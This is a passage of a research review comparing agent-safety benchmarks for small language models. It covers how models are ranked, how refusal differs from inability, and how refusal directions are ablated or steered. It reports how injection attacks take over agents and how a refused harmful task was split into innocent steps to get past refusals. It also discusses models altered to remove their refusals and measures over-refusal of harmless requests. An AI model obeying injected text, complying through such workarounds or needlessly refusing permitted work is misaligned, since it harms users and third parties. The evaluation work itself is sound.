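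| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, including the large ones, but the second-worst InjecAgent score. GPT-4.1 nano was the best of the 18 on InjecAgent but came thirteenth on AgentHarm. Which small model looks safest as an agent therefore depends on the benchmark. Mistral Nemo did badly on both tests and o3-mini did well on both, so a good score on one doesn't always come with a bad score on the other. The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm scores was −0.33 across all the models tested on both. A separate calculation for the nine models in the table gives −0.43, but nine models are too few for that figure to mean much.

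Part of Llama's odd position comes from how InjecAgent handles invalid outputs. Llama's score of 0.32 counts only valid outputs, which it produced in just 116 of 300 cases. It would score 0.74 if every invalid output counted as safe and 0.12 if every one counted as a successful attack. The gap is much smaller for GPT-4.1 nano, which would score 0.95 and 0.78 under the same two assumptions.

These tests can reasonably disagree because they measure different things. AgentHarm measures whether an agent will do harm when its user wants it to, and InjecAgent measures whether a third party can take it over. An agent that refuses harmful requests may still be taken over, just as someone who would never commit fraud may still fall for a forged email. Buyers can be misled when a developer publishes one of these scores as the model's "agent safety" and they assume it covers what the other tests measure.

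Li and colleagues found a similar lack of agreement in newer models. In their survey of agent-safety benchmarks, they tested 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which checks whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). W is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models on AgentHarm, with a harm score of 0.04, but every injection attack on it in AgentDojo succeeded. Grok 4.20 had the worst AgentHarm score, 0.74, but the best AgentDojo result, with 40% of attacks succeeding.

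None of this study's 12 models is small, although GPT-OSS-20B comes close. Of the 11 models that finished every test, ten scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, so it barely ranked them and the finding rests on the other three tests.

#### The correlation that disappeared

The July audit also shows that small panels can produce misleading correlations. With its first seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity was −0.64, which suggested that models that resisted harmful tasks also raised more false alarms about harmless behavior. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the auditors drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the 18-model result is fragile, since leaving out any one developer's models gives correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39.

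The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20. Many comparisons of chat and agent safety use fewer than ten models, so they deserve the same suspicion whether they find a strong relationship or none.

R-Judge's official score has a fault of its own. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

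$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this program scores 0.690 without reading the records. That is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, though all five can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the harmless records safe but scored only 0.702. A chat test that counts only refusals likewise gives a high score to a model that refuses everything.

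### Do refusal tests measure one thing?

Chat-refusal scores can be treated as a single predictor only if different chat tests rank models similarly. On the whole, chat tests agree with each other more than agent tests do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared eight safety benchmarks using the 134 models with complete results, out of a larger group ranging from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters. Results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with willingness to answer harmless questions that look harmful. Models with high refusal scores therefore tend to refuse more of these harmless questions too, so the scores partly measure general strictness.

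Not every refusal test fits this pattern. AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, grouped instead with a test of health questions, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. One common factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It evaluated 37 alignment behaviors, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that they form one general factor, although such a factor can still predict a particular behavior poorly.

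#### Old prompts and new ones

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested whether models' refusal rankings hold when the prompts change. A model may have seen a fixed benchmark's prompts in training because they are public. They had a language model write new harmful requests based on recorded AI incidents, filtered these for validity, and kept those that best distinguished between models in an open-weight panel. They tested 24 models and compared the results with an existing leaderboard, aiXamine. All the tests were in chat, without tools.

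They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between the leaderboard's overall safety score and the new prompts, τ was −0.016, meaning the two agreed on about half of the pairs, as expected by chance. The leaderboard's score averages seven tests of refusal and two that check whether the model's output contains harmful language. On those two, models that refuse firmly tend to score lower than models that answer at length, so the two kinds of test pull the average in opposite directions. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, or agreement on about 84% of pairs.

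Refusal tests thus predict other refusal tests fairly well, but averaging hid this. Deniz and colleagues argue that safety leaderboards in general have the same problem, but their own check does not support this. On ten models shared with HELM Safety, the HELM average agreed slightly better with results on the new prompts than HELM's refusal-only score did (0.600 against 0.511).

The new prompts also spread the models out. The models in the paper's main comparison score between 85.6% and 99.3% on the leaderboard, but scored between 51.7% and 99.4% on the new prompts. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% to 51.7%, while Qwen3.5 27B rose from last place to third. The spread is wide partly because the researchers chose prompts on which models disagree, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

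On the new prompts, Gemma 3 1B gave safe replies 93.8% of the time and Gemma 3 27B only 85.5%, apparently because the larger model often adds an ethical disclaimer and then answers in full. But when Yu and colleagues let the same two models search Wikipedia, the 1B model refused far fewer harmful web tasks than the 27B model. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a harder chat test will not always correct the ranking of small models, and may give a higher score to one that loses most of its refusals as an agent.

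#### Inside HarmBench

HELM Safety combines four refusal tests, but most of them no longer separate models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety's results for 81 models and found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of the four tests. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still has much effect on how the models rank.

Stewart and colleagues then asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. If it does, a model's overall strictness and a prompt's difficulty should be enough to predict whether the model refuses that prompt. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best predictor that assumed a single tendency had an error (log-loss) of 0.322. Allowing separate tendencies for direct harmful requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text cut this to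 0.258.

The copyright prompts make up a quarter of the set and differ from the rest. Whether a model recites a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorized the lyric in training, which has little to do with how it handles harmful requests. Without these prompts, adding a second tendency still improved the predictions, but by much less (from 0.293 to 0.278), and strictness on direct requests correlated 0.785 with strictness on contextual ones. The audit shows that HarmBench's total mixes different behaviors, but leaving out the copyright prompts solves most of the problem for someone who only wants to rank models by refusal.

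Mixing the three kinds of prompt can also distort comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall strictness, 13 of the 398 prompts favored one developer. Scoring each kind separately reduced this to one prompt. These results come from HELM's grading of HarmBench, which uses two language-model judges and a strict pass mark. They could differ under the benchmark's original grader.

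#### The effect of the judge

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the prompts of five chat benchmarks from their judges, then graded the answers to each set of prompts with all five judges. They used 13 open-weight models: four standard ones of 7 to 9 billion parameters, six versions that others had fine-tuned, and three with their refusals deliberately removed.

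Changing the judge on the same prompts typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts under the same judge (median standard deviation of 0.155 versus 0.099). The extreme case was the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, whose own judge marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four judges marked 12% to 45% of the same answers unsafe.

The models at either end of the ranking mostly kept their places. Gemma 2 9B was always among the three safest, and two of the models without refusals were always among the four least safe. Ranks in the middle varied much more, and a model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine places depending on the test. A company that adapts a small model to its own field is likely to end up with a model like this, whose chat ranking is unreliable even before anyone gives it tools.

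The chat benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. Many of the forbidden tool calls in the matched experiments are forbidden mainly to protect privacy. Because the benchmarks rank models differently on privacy in text, no single benchmark is likely to be a good guide to which agents will protect patient records.

### Refusal and general capability

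It is also possible that a refusal score measures capability rather than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to safety benchmarks in general in *Safetywashing*. If a test mostly rewards capable models, a developer can train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

To look for this, they combined a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each chat model, weighting the benchmarks to capture the most variation among models. They then correlated that score with each safety benchmark. Several supposed safety tests tracked capability closely. MT-Bench, which some developers treated as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score.

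Refusal under jailbreaks did not rise with capability. On HarmBench requests with three kinds of jailbreak, the correlations with capability were −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43, so the more capable models were if anything slightly easier to break. The charge of safetywashing, that a safety score mostly measures general capability, therefore did not apply to this kind of test even in 2024. The models tested were from that time, such as Llama 3 70B and Gemma 1.1 2B, and developers have since changed their safety training.

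In the July 2026 audit, general knowledge correlated +0.08 with safety under jailbreaks across 21 models from 2024 and 2025. In a larger panel of 41 that included newer models, the correlation was +0.34, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60. Newer capable models may be getting better at resisting jailbreaks, but the difference between the two panels could be chance, and the knowledge tests don't measure skill with tools. The objection is stronger against R-Judge, whose official F1 score correlated +0.76 with MMLU. Much of that score seems to reflect the ability to read and understand a long record.

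Capability explains little of how well models resist jailbreaks, and the developer seems to matter more. Among the more knowledgeable models in the larger panel, safety under jailbreaks ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, and the differences between developers remained after the auditors adjusted for knowledge. When models from the same developer were compared, the more knowledgeable ones resisted better at OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen and worse at Meta, Google and Mistral, though each pattern comes from only four to eight models. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a developer's smallest model ranks the same as its largest.

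## Telling refusal apart from inability in small models

Many agent tests count a run as safe if it caused no harm. A harmless run may mean that the model refused, never used its tools, or tried the task and failed. Small models often do the last two, so a low harm rate alone does not show that a model is cautious. The difference matters because a model that refuses should still refuse after it is made more capable, while one that was only incompetent may start doing harm.

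### Harm with and without a tool call

Nawal and colleagues designed their test of seven small models to keep these cases apart. Each of their 296 harmful requests came with the address of a real web page that would help with it, and they scored the final answer whether or not the model used its tool to fetch the page. Total harm then has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call})$$

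The first part covers answers that a model wrote after fetching the page, and the second covers answers that it wrote from what it had learned in training. For Llama 3.2 3B the sum is

$$0.642 \times 0.511 + 0.358 \times 0 = 0.328,$$

and for Mistral 7B it is

$$0.078 \times 1.00 + 0.922 \times 0.645 \approx 0.67.$$

| Model | Call rate | Harmful answers after a call | Harmful answers without a call | Total harm |
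|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 51.1% | 0% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 60.1% | 0% | 42.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 68.7% | 22% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 78.2% | 4% | 55.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 100% | 64.5% | 67.2% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 76.8% | 30% | 69.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 86.8% | 7% | 78.7% |

Mistral 7B looks by far the safest of the seven models by call rate, but it ranks only fifth safest by total harm. Llama 3.2 3B called the tool eight times as often and did half as much harm. Mistral's 100% rate after a call is based on only 23 calls. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between call rate and total harm is 0.46, so ranking them by calls alone would give a rough and sometimes badly wrong order.

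The two Llama models' figures depend heavily on the rating at which an answer counts as harmful. The threshold was 3 out of 5, a rating the rubric describes as "not glaringly inappropriate". If only 4 and 5 count, the rate of harmful answers after a tool call falls from 51% to 18% for the 3B model and from 60% to 24% for the 8B model, but stays at 59% or more for the other five models. A weak model could plausibly earn a 3 with vague text on the right subject, so some of the Llamas' answers rated 3 may be failed attempts at more harmful ones.

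The formula also helps in judging defenses. Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning in the system prompt with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls. This cut Mistral 7B's call rate from 12.5% to 6.1% and Hermes 3's from 78.7% to 42.9%, but slightly raised Qwen2.5 7B's. If the requests that no longer led to a call had the same rate of harmful answers as the model's other requests without a call, total harm would fall by about 17 percentage points for Hermes but only about 2 for Mistral, which mostly answers harmfully without the tool anyway.

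### Few calls can look like caution

When the harm is the action itself, such as making a payment or leaking a record, a model that makes no call does no harm of that kind. The second part of the formula is then zero, and the unsafe-call rate is the call rate multiplied by the share of calls that are unsafe. A model can therefore get a low rate just by rarely using its tools.

Command R 7B had the lowest unsafe-call rate of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, but when it did call a tool, it was no safer than Qwen3 14B, which had the highest rate. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. Qwen called a tool on about 59% of harmful requests, and about 92% of those calls were unsafe.

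However, a general tendency not to call tools only partly explains the low call rate of Command R, the 7B model. It called a tool on 40% of harmless requests and made about 72% fewer calls when the request was harmful. Llama 3.1 70B called a tool on 83% of harmless requests and, based on its unsafe-call rate, an estimated 29% to 40% of harmful ones, a drop of 52% to 65%. Relative to its overall tool use, the 7B model was therefore slightly more selective than the 70B one.

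Cartagena and Teixeira's safe rates contain the same ambiguity. In four of their six domains, any call to a data tool counts as forbidden. A run therefore counts as safe mainly when the model doesn't call those tools, and the safe rate partly measures how readily a model calls tools.

Call rates also depend on how much of the information needed for the call is in the request. When Nawal and colleagues left out the web address, so that the model had to supply one itself, Qwen2.5 7B's call rate fell from 70% to 16%, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell only from 64% to 50%. The gap between the two models grew from 6 to 34 percentage points, although the models and the harm in the requests were unchanged.

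### Harmless twins

The usual remedy is a benign control, a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. If a model does the harmless task but not the harmful one, inability is an unlikely explanation. All seven of Nawal and colleagues' models passed a simple version of this check, calling the tool on 95% to 100% of requests to summarize the same page.

For Mistral 7B, that control was misleading. The model fetched the page on 95% of summary requests, which makes its 7.8% rate on harmful requests look like strong caution. When the researchers kept the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, such as fact-checking, Mistral fetched the page on only 33% of requests, while the other six models did so almost every time. In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of 147 requests with neutral wording. Mistral called the tool on 7.5% of these,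 compared with 98% to 100% for the others. It seems to have used the tool reliably for summaries and seldom for anything else, whether harmful or not.

For most of the other models, the same experiment is evidence of real caution. Llama 3.2 3B called the tool on 99% of the neutral versions and 33% of the originals, and Granite fell from 98% to 27%. Mistral Nemo fell only from 100% to 96%, so it could call the tool but showed very little caution. The requested action mattered more than the topic. Averaged over the seven models, restoring the harmful action lowered the call rate by 19 points, while restoring the harmful topic lowered it by 8.

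#### Paired tasks on the web

*SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its 250 harmful tasks with a harmless task in similar words. The agent works on copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. In one pair, the harmful task is to send the shop's owner a blackmail message through the contact form, and the harmless task is to send a thank-you note.

Human graders scored two agents on the 150 hand-written harmful tasks. Qwen2-VL 72B refused 0.7% of them, tried and failed on 77.1%, and completed 22.2%. A test that recorded only completed harm would have scored it 78% safe, although it almost never refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64%, tried and failed on 30%, and completed 6%.

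To remove the effect of ability, Tur and colleagues calculate a normalized safety score. With $R = 1$ for a completed task and 0 otherwise, and with $S_i$ and $H_i$ as the harmless and harmful versions of task $i$,

$$\text{NSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i R(S_i)\,R(H_i)}{\sum_i R(S_i)}.$$

The score is the share of tasks whose harmful version the agent did not complete, counting only tasks whose harmless version it did complete. A language-model judge determined the refusal rates below.

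| Agent | Refused | Normalized safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.4% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o mini is the only small model here, and it did about as well as GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 90B refused a third as often as GPT-4o but scored slightly higher, possibly because it is unreliable. The score excludes tasks that an agent can never do, but not tasks that it does only some of the time. Suppose an agent never refuses and completes any task, harmful or harmless, half the time at random. Of the tasks whose harmless version it completed, it would fail half of the harmful versions and score 50%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small models are often erratic in this way, so a tester would need to run both versions of each task several times before treating such a score as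 evidence of caution.

#### Twins that differ by one fact

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmful tasks with almost identical harmless twins. Its agents operate a computer through its screen and do ordinary office tasks, and they can recognize the harm only by combining facts from different pages. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa booking for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. In the harmless twin, the tub is at 32 °C and nothing else changes. The booking site logs what the agent confirmed, so the test needs no judge.

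| Agent | Carried out the harmful version | Completed the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 45.8% | 60.0% |
| OpenCUA 32B | 82.2% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 78.4% |

UI-TARS, the one small model, carried out far fewer harmful bookings than OpenCUA, but it also finished far fewer harmless ones. Dividing the harmful completion rate by the harmless one gives 76% for UI-TARS and 83% for OpenCUA, so most of the gap between them disappears. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which the user's instruction stated the danger explicitly. UI-TARS then made the harmful booking 51% of the time, which was no less often than before, within the margin of error. A cautious model would have stopped more often after the warning.

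Inability can also make a large model look safer than it is. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort has a near-perfect harm score, but it ran out of steps in 93% of the harmful runs and did not finish 75% of the matching harmless tasks.

### Requests that a model does not understand

If a model fails to carry out a harmful request because it cannot understand it, a harm score counts the failure as safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) translated the 296 harmful requests into six languages and kept the web pages in English. Four of its ten models were small open-weight ones: Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages for these four.

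| | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call rate | 61.7% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Harmful answers after a call | 64.3% | 58.4% | 52.7% |

The models were not refusing more in the second row, although it looks like an improvement in safety. Refusals stayed near 25% of scored answers, while unusable answers rose from 8% to 22%. In a separate check without tools, the researchers asked the four models to state each request's goal in English. The models managed this for 99% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the four lower-resource languages.

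Failing to understand a request also did little to prevent harmful answers. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, the small models gave harmful answers to 54% of the requests they had not understood, compared with 64% for the same requests in English. They had just fetched a page of relevant material and could presumably repeat it without understanding what the user wanted. For requests they did understand, the rate was about the same as in English, at 71% compared with 68%.

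The models also called the tool more often, so total harm probably rose. Multiplying the averages in the table puts it at about 40% in English and 49% in the four lower-resource languages. Nawal and colleagues found a significant rise for Hindi, Swahili and Haitian Creole.

An automated audit sorted the harmless answers by type. Refusals made up 70% of the small models' harmless answers in English but 27% in Igbo, while failures made up 24% in English and 71% in Igbo. No human checked these labels, and some answers labeled as failures were generic text, which a model might also produce to withhold help. In a related experiment with answers in Igbo or Swahili, counting only the clearer failures lowered the failure share of harmless answers from 79% to 63%, still well above the 18% that were refusals.

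Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight hosted model, had the opposite problem. It was capable of doing harm in Igbo but did not keep the caution it showed in English. In English it called the tool on 21% of harmful requests and gave harmful answers after 44% of those calls. In Igbo the figures were 77% and 80%, so the share of requests that led to harm through tool use rose from about 9% to about 62%. As a group, the hosted models understood the translated requests much better than the small open-weight models did.

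### Longer tasks

Small models might also fail more often as tasks get longer. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 375 harmful tasks at three lengths and 60 harmless ones, in a simulated environment with 53 tools. Some models refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and explain that the longer tasks exceed the model's planning skills, and this inability shows up as a refusal.

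The paper's second experiment makes this explanation doubtful. The harness gave the model the correct tool for each step, so the model no longer had to plan. If failed plans had been inflating the refusal rate, it should have fallen, but it rose for all eight models. The table shows the three smallest. Two are lightweight hosted models, and the third, Qwen3 32B, is too large to count as small.

| Model | Refused harmful, choosing own tools | Refused harmless, choosing own tools | Refused harmful, tools supplied | Refused harmless, tools supplied |
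|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.0% | 10.0% | 95.2% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 15.0% | 73.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.0% | 19.0% | 40.0% | 8.3% |

Having to plan may have distracted the models from the harm, as Ma and colleagues also suggest, or the list of tools may have made the user's purpose more obvious. Either effect could be larger than any effect of failed plans. Counting the failed runs at each task length would help separate these effects.

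The inability explanation fits Qwen3 32B's harmless tasks better. It refused 19% of them when it had to choose its own tools and 8% when it did not, so some of those refusals may have been failed plans, although the difference is only about six tasks. When it chose its own tools, it refused harmless tasks slightly more often than harmful ones, so its refusals were almost useless for telling whether a request was harmful. Its weak planning did not prevent it from doing damage, since it carried out an average of 79% of the harmful steps in a task, compared with 13% for GPT-5 mini.

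### Does size predict anything?

Some very small models do refuse, at least in chat. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 630 questions about 76 types of crime, using various jailbreaks. Gemma 2B was the smallest model and among the most resistant, refusing between 63% and 92% of the questions depending on the attack. Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 67B were far easier to jailbreak.

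Tseng and colleagues considered whether Gemma was too weak to give a harmful answer. They conclude that it was mostly refusing, because in the minority of cases where it complied, its answers had several steps and were about as specific as those of larger models. This evidence is good but not conclusive. They counted every answer with the lowest harm score as a refusal, so some of those refusals may have been useless answers, and the questions that Gemma answered may have been the easier ones. They also gave it no tools, and in Yu and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model's refusals fell the most once it had a search tool.

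Among the seven models in the first table, the smallest did the least harm and the largest did the most. Within families, Llama 3.2 3B also did less harm than Llama 3.1 8B (33% and 42%), and Mistral 7B did less than Mistral Nemo 12B (67% and 79%). The Gemma 3 results are compatible with this because Yu and colleagues measured refusals, and a larger model may refuse more reliably but still do more damage with the requests it accepts.

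Training made a bigger difference than size did. Hermes 3 8B is Nous Research's version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same number of parameters. It did harm on 70% of requests, against 42% for Meta's version. This 27-point gap is almost three times the gap between Meta's 3B and 8B models. Both 8B models could use the tool almost perfectly on harmless requests.

Comparisons between developers' large and lightweight hosted models are similarly uneven. In Ma and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini refused 76% of harmful tasks and GPT-5 refused 78%. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more harmful tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro (58% and 39%), but it also refused 15% of harmless tasks, compared with 2% for Pro. A low parameter count therefore suggests that a model may misunderstand requests or misuse its tools, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

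### When an unable model becomes able

The share of harmful tasks that a model attempts is a rough ceiling on the harm it could do if it became more competent without refusing more often. In the human grading of SafeArena runs, Qwen2-VL 72B attempted 99% of the harmful tasks and completed 22%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 36% and completed 6%. If each model completed every task it attempted, its harmful-task completion rate would rise by 77 percentage points for Qwen and 30 for Claude. Tur and colleagues call Llama 3.2 90B a safer alternative because of its normalized safety score. But the model refused only 11% of the harmful tasks, so if unreliability raised that score, its advantage could shrink as it became a better agent.

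Changing the harness can make the same model more competent. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) gave models authorized tasks such as locating a flaw in a piece of software. Their first harness accepted only tool calls in exactly the right format, and several models failed in pilot runs mostly because of formatting errors. They switched to a more forgiving harness that listed the available files at the start, opened a file for any model that kept requesting the list, and repaired two common formatting errors. If a developer tested a model's safety with the stricter harness, a few changes like these in the product would undermine the result.

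The study also shows that a low success rate is weak evidence of refusal. David and Gervais compared standard models with versions that other people had altered to remove most refusals. The standard Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of its security runs and the altered version in 14%, yet they recorded no refusals in the 31B runs. A similar gap appeared on ordinary coding tasks, which suggests that the two versions differed in general skill. The two small models were held back by inability rather than refusal, since removing refusals did not help them. The altered Qwen2.5-Coder 7B succeeded in 2% of runs and the standard one in 5%, and the altered Llama 3.1 8B could not follow the tool format.

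Users can also make up for a model's lack of skill. Tur and colleagues took 49 harmful tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused and gave them to it as a series of innocent-looking steps, such as opening the forum and clicking the button for a new post, and it completed all 49. They split the tasks to get around refusals, but splitting a task also does the planning for the agent, so it would probably help a weak model that had failed for lack of skill.

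More competence does not always bring more harm. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 24% of Zhou and colleagues' harmless tasks at high effort and 84% at low effort. Its harm rate rose only from 0.2% to 3.6%, so at low effort it was avoiding harm while completing most of the harmless tasks. None of these studies tested this in a small model by improving its harness and measuring harm again.

The language results suggest that the effect on small models could be in either direction. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it for the right reason. If a harness translated Igbo or Lao requests into English, and small models treated the translations like requests originally written in English, the share of calls followed by a harmful answer would rise from about 53% to 64%. But the call rate would fall from 92% to 62%, so total harm would drop from about 49% to 40%.

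## Experiments that change a model's refusals and watch its tool calls

The comparisons so far tested models as their developers released them, so they show how often refusals and unsafe tool calls occur together, but not whether refusing prevents the calls. To test that, researchers change how often a model refuses, either by altering its internal activations while it runs or by retraining it, and then observe its tool calls. Both methods usually need access to the weights, so much of this work uses small open-weight models.

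### The refusal direction

At each of its layers, a language model represents the text it has read as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To estimate a refusal direction, researchers record the activations just before the model begins its reply. They average them over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

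$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

For a new request with activations $x$, the refusal signal is the dot product $r \cdot x$. If a layer had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones, the direction $r$ would be (1, 0) and the signal would be the first activation.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that one such direction largely controls refusal in chat. As *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) summarizes the result, removing the direction suppresses refusals, and adding it can make a model refuse harmless requests. Researchers can intervene on it in three ways:

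- Ablation subtracts $(r \cdot x)\,r$ from the activations, which sets the signal to zero.
- Steering adds $c\,r$ for some number $c$. A positive $c$ promotes refusal and a negative one encourages compliance, as *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) explains.
- Patching replaces the signal with its value from another run, such as the chat version of the same request.

Gupta and colleagues estimated the direction for each of their five models from chat prompts alone, then checked whether it controlled refusal in chat. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 33% in Command R 7B, from 49% to 33% in Mistral 7B and from 71% to 59% in Llama 3.1 70B. Refusals rose to 94% in Qwen3 14B and 100% in Gemma 3 27B, so the direction is unlikely to cause refusal in those two models. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it barely changes the model's output on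 ordinary requests, so the results for the other four models are weaker evidence about refusal itself.

### The signal when tools are present

With tools available, the average signal on harmful requests fell in four of the five models and hardly moved in Llama. In all five, a low signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, highest for Llama. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower signal than a randomly chosen run without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal therefore helps predict which of Llama's runs will include an unsafe call, but a drop in the signal cannot explain why tools made Llama less safe.

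Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of requests along with the tools, so they could not attribute the drop to either one. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues kept AgentHarm's requests as written and changed only the instructions and tools around them. They tested eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the table gives refusal rates for the four small ones.

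| Model | Chat | Agent-style prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in text | Told to make the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Telling the models they were agents made little difference to refusals. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when they were told to answer in conversation. Telling them to make the call lowered refusals further. The scoring also changed, from a judge model for the chat replies to a program that checked for harmful calls in the runs with tools.

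Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' activations, both in chat and with tools, but with tools a model needed a much stronger harm signal before it refused. When the researchers gradually weakened the refusal direction, the models stopped refusing with tools before they stopped refusing in chat.

Gupta and colleagues' direction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so it partly measures recognition of harm. If tool descriptions shift the activations of harmful and harmless requests in the same way, the average signal can fall while the two kinds of request remain easy to tell apart.

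### Restoring and strengthening the signal

If losing the signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues gave each model tools and 300 harmful requests, and patched the signal back to its chat value.

| Model | Requests with an unsafe call | Unsafe calls reversed by patching | Reversed because the model made no call | Unsafe share of remaining calls |
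|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 24% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 20% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 12% | 34% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 13% | 9% | 96% |

Patching reversed about 36 of Qwen's roughly 150 unsafe calls, and in about 22 of those reversals the model stopped calling tools. It reversed 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls, but there were only about 39 to begin with, and in nearly every reversal the model made no call. Llama's 13% reversal rate is weak evidence in either direction because its average signal had not fallen, so patching had little to restore.

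The patch also changes only one number at one layer. Refusal may depend on other directions, other layers or later words in the reply, so the tool calls it did not reverse may still be affected by refusal.

Steering can raise the signal above its chat level. In Mistral, strong steering cut unsafe calls from 27% to 1% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 51% to 5%. Llama's useful calls fell by a similar share. In Qwen, the strongest steering that left the output readable cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% and harmless tool use from 66% to 48%.

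Milder steering sometimes worked better. Steering at about half the strength cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% with no loss of harmless tool use, and the unsafe share of its calls fell from 70% to 56%. This was the best result in the set, though the researchers tried several settings. Mild steering also cut Command R's unsafe calls from 12% to 4%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 18%.

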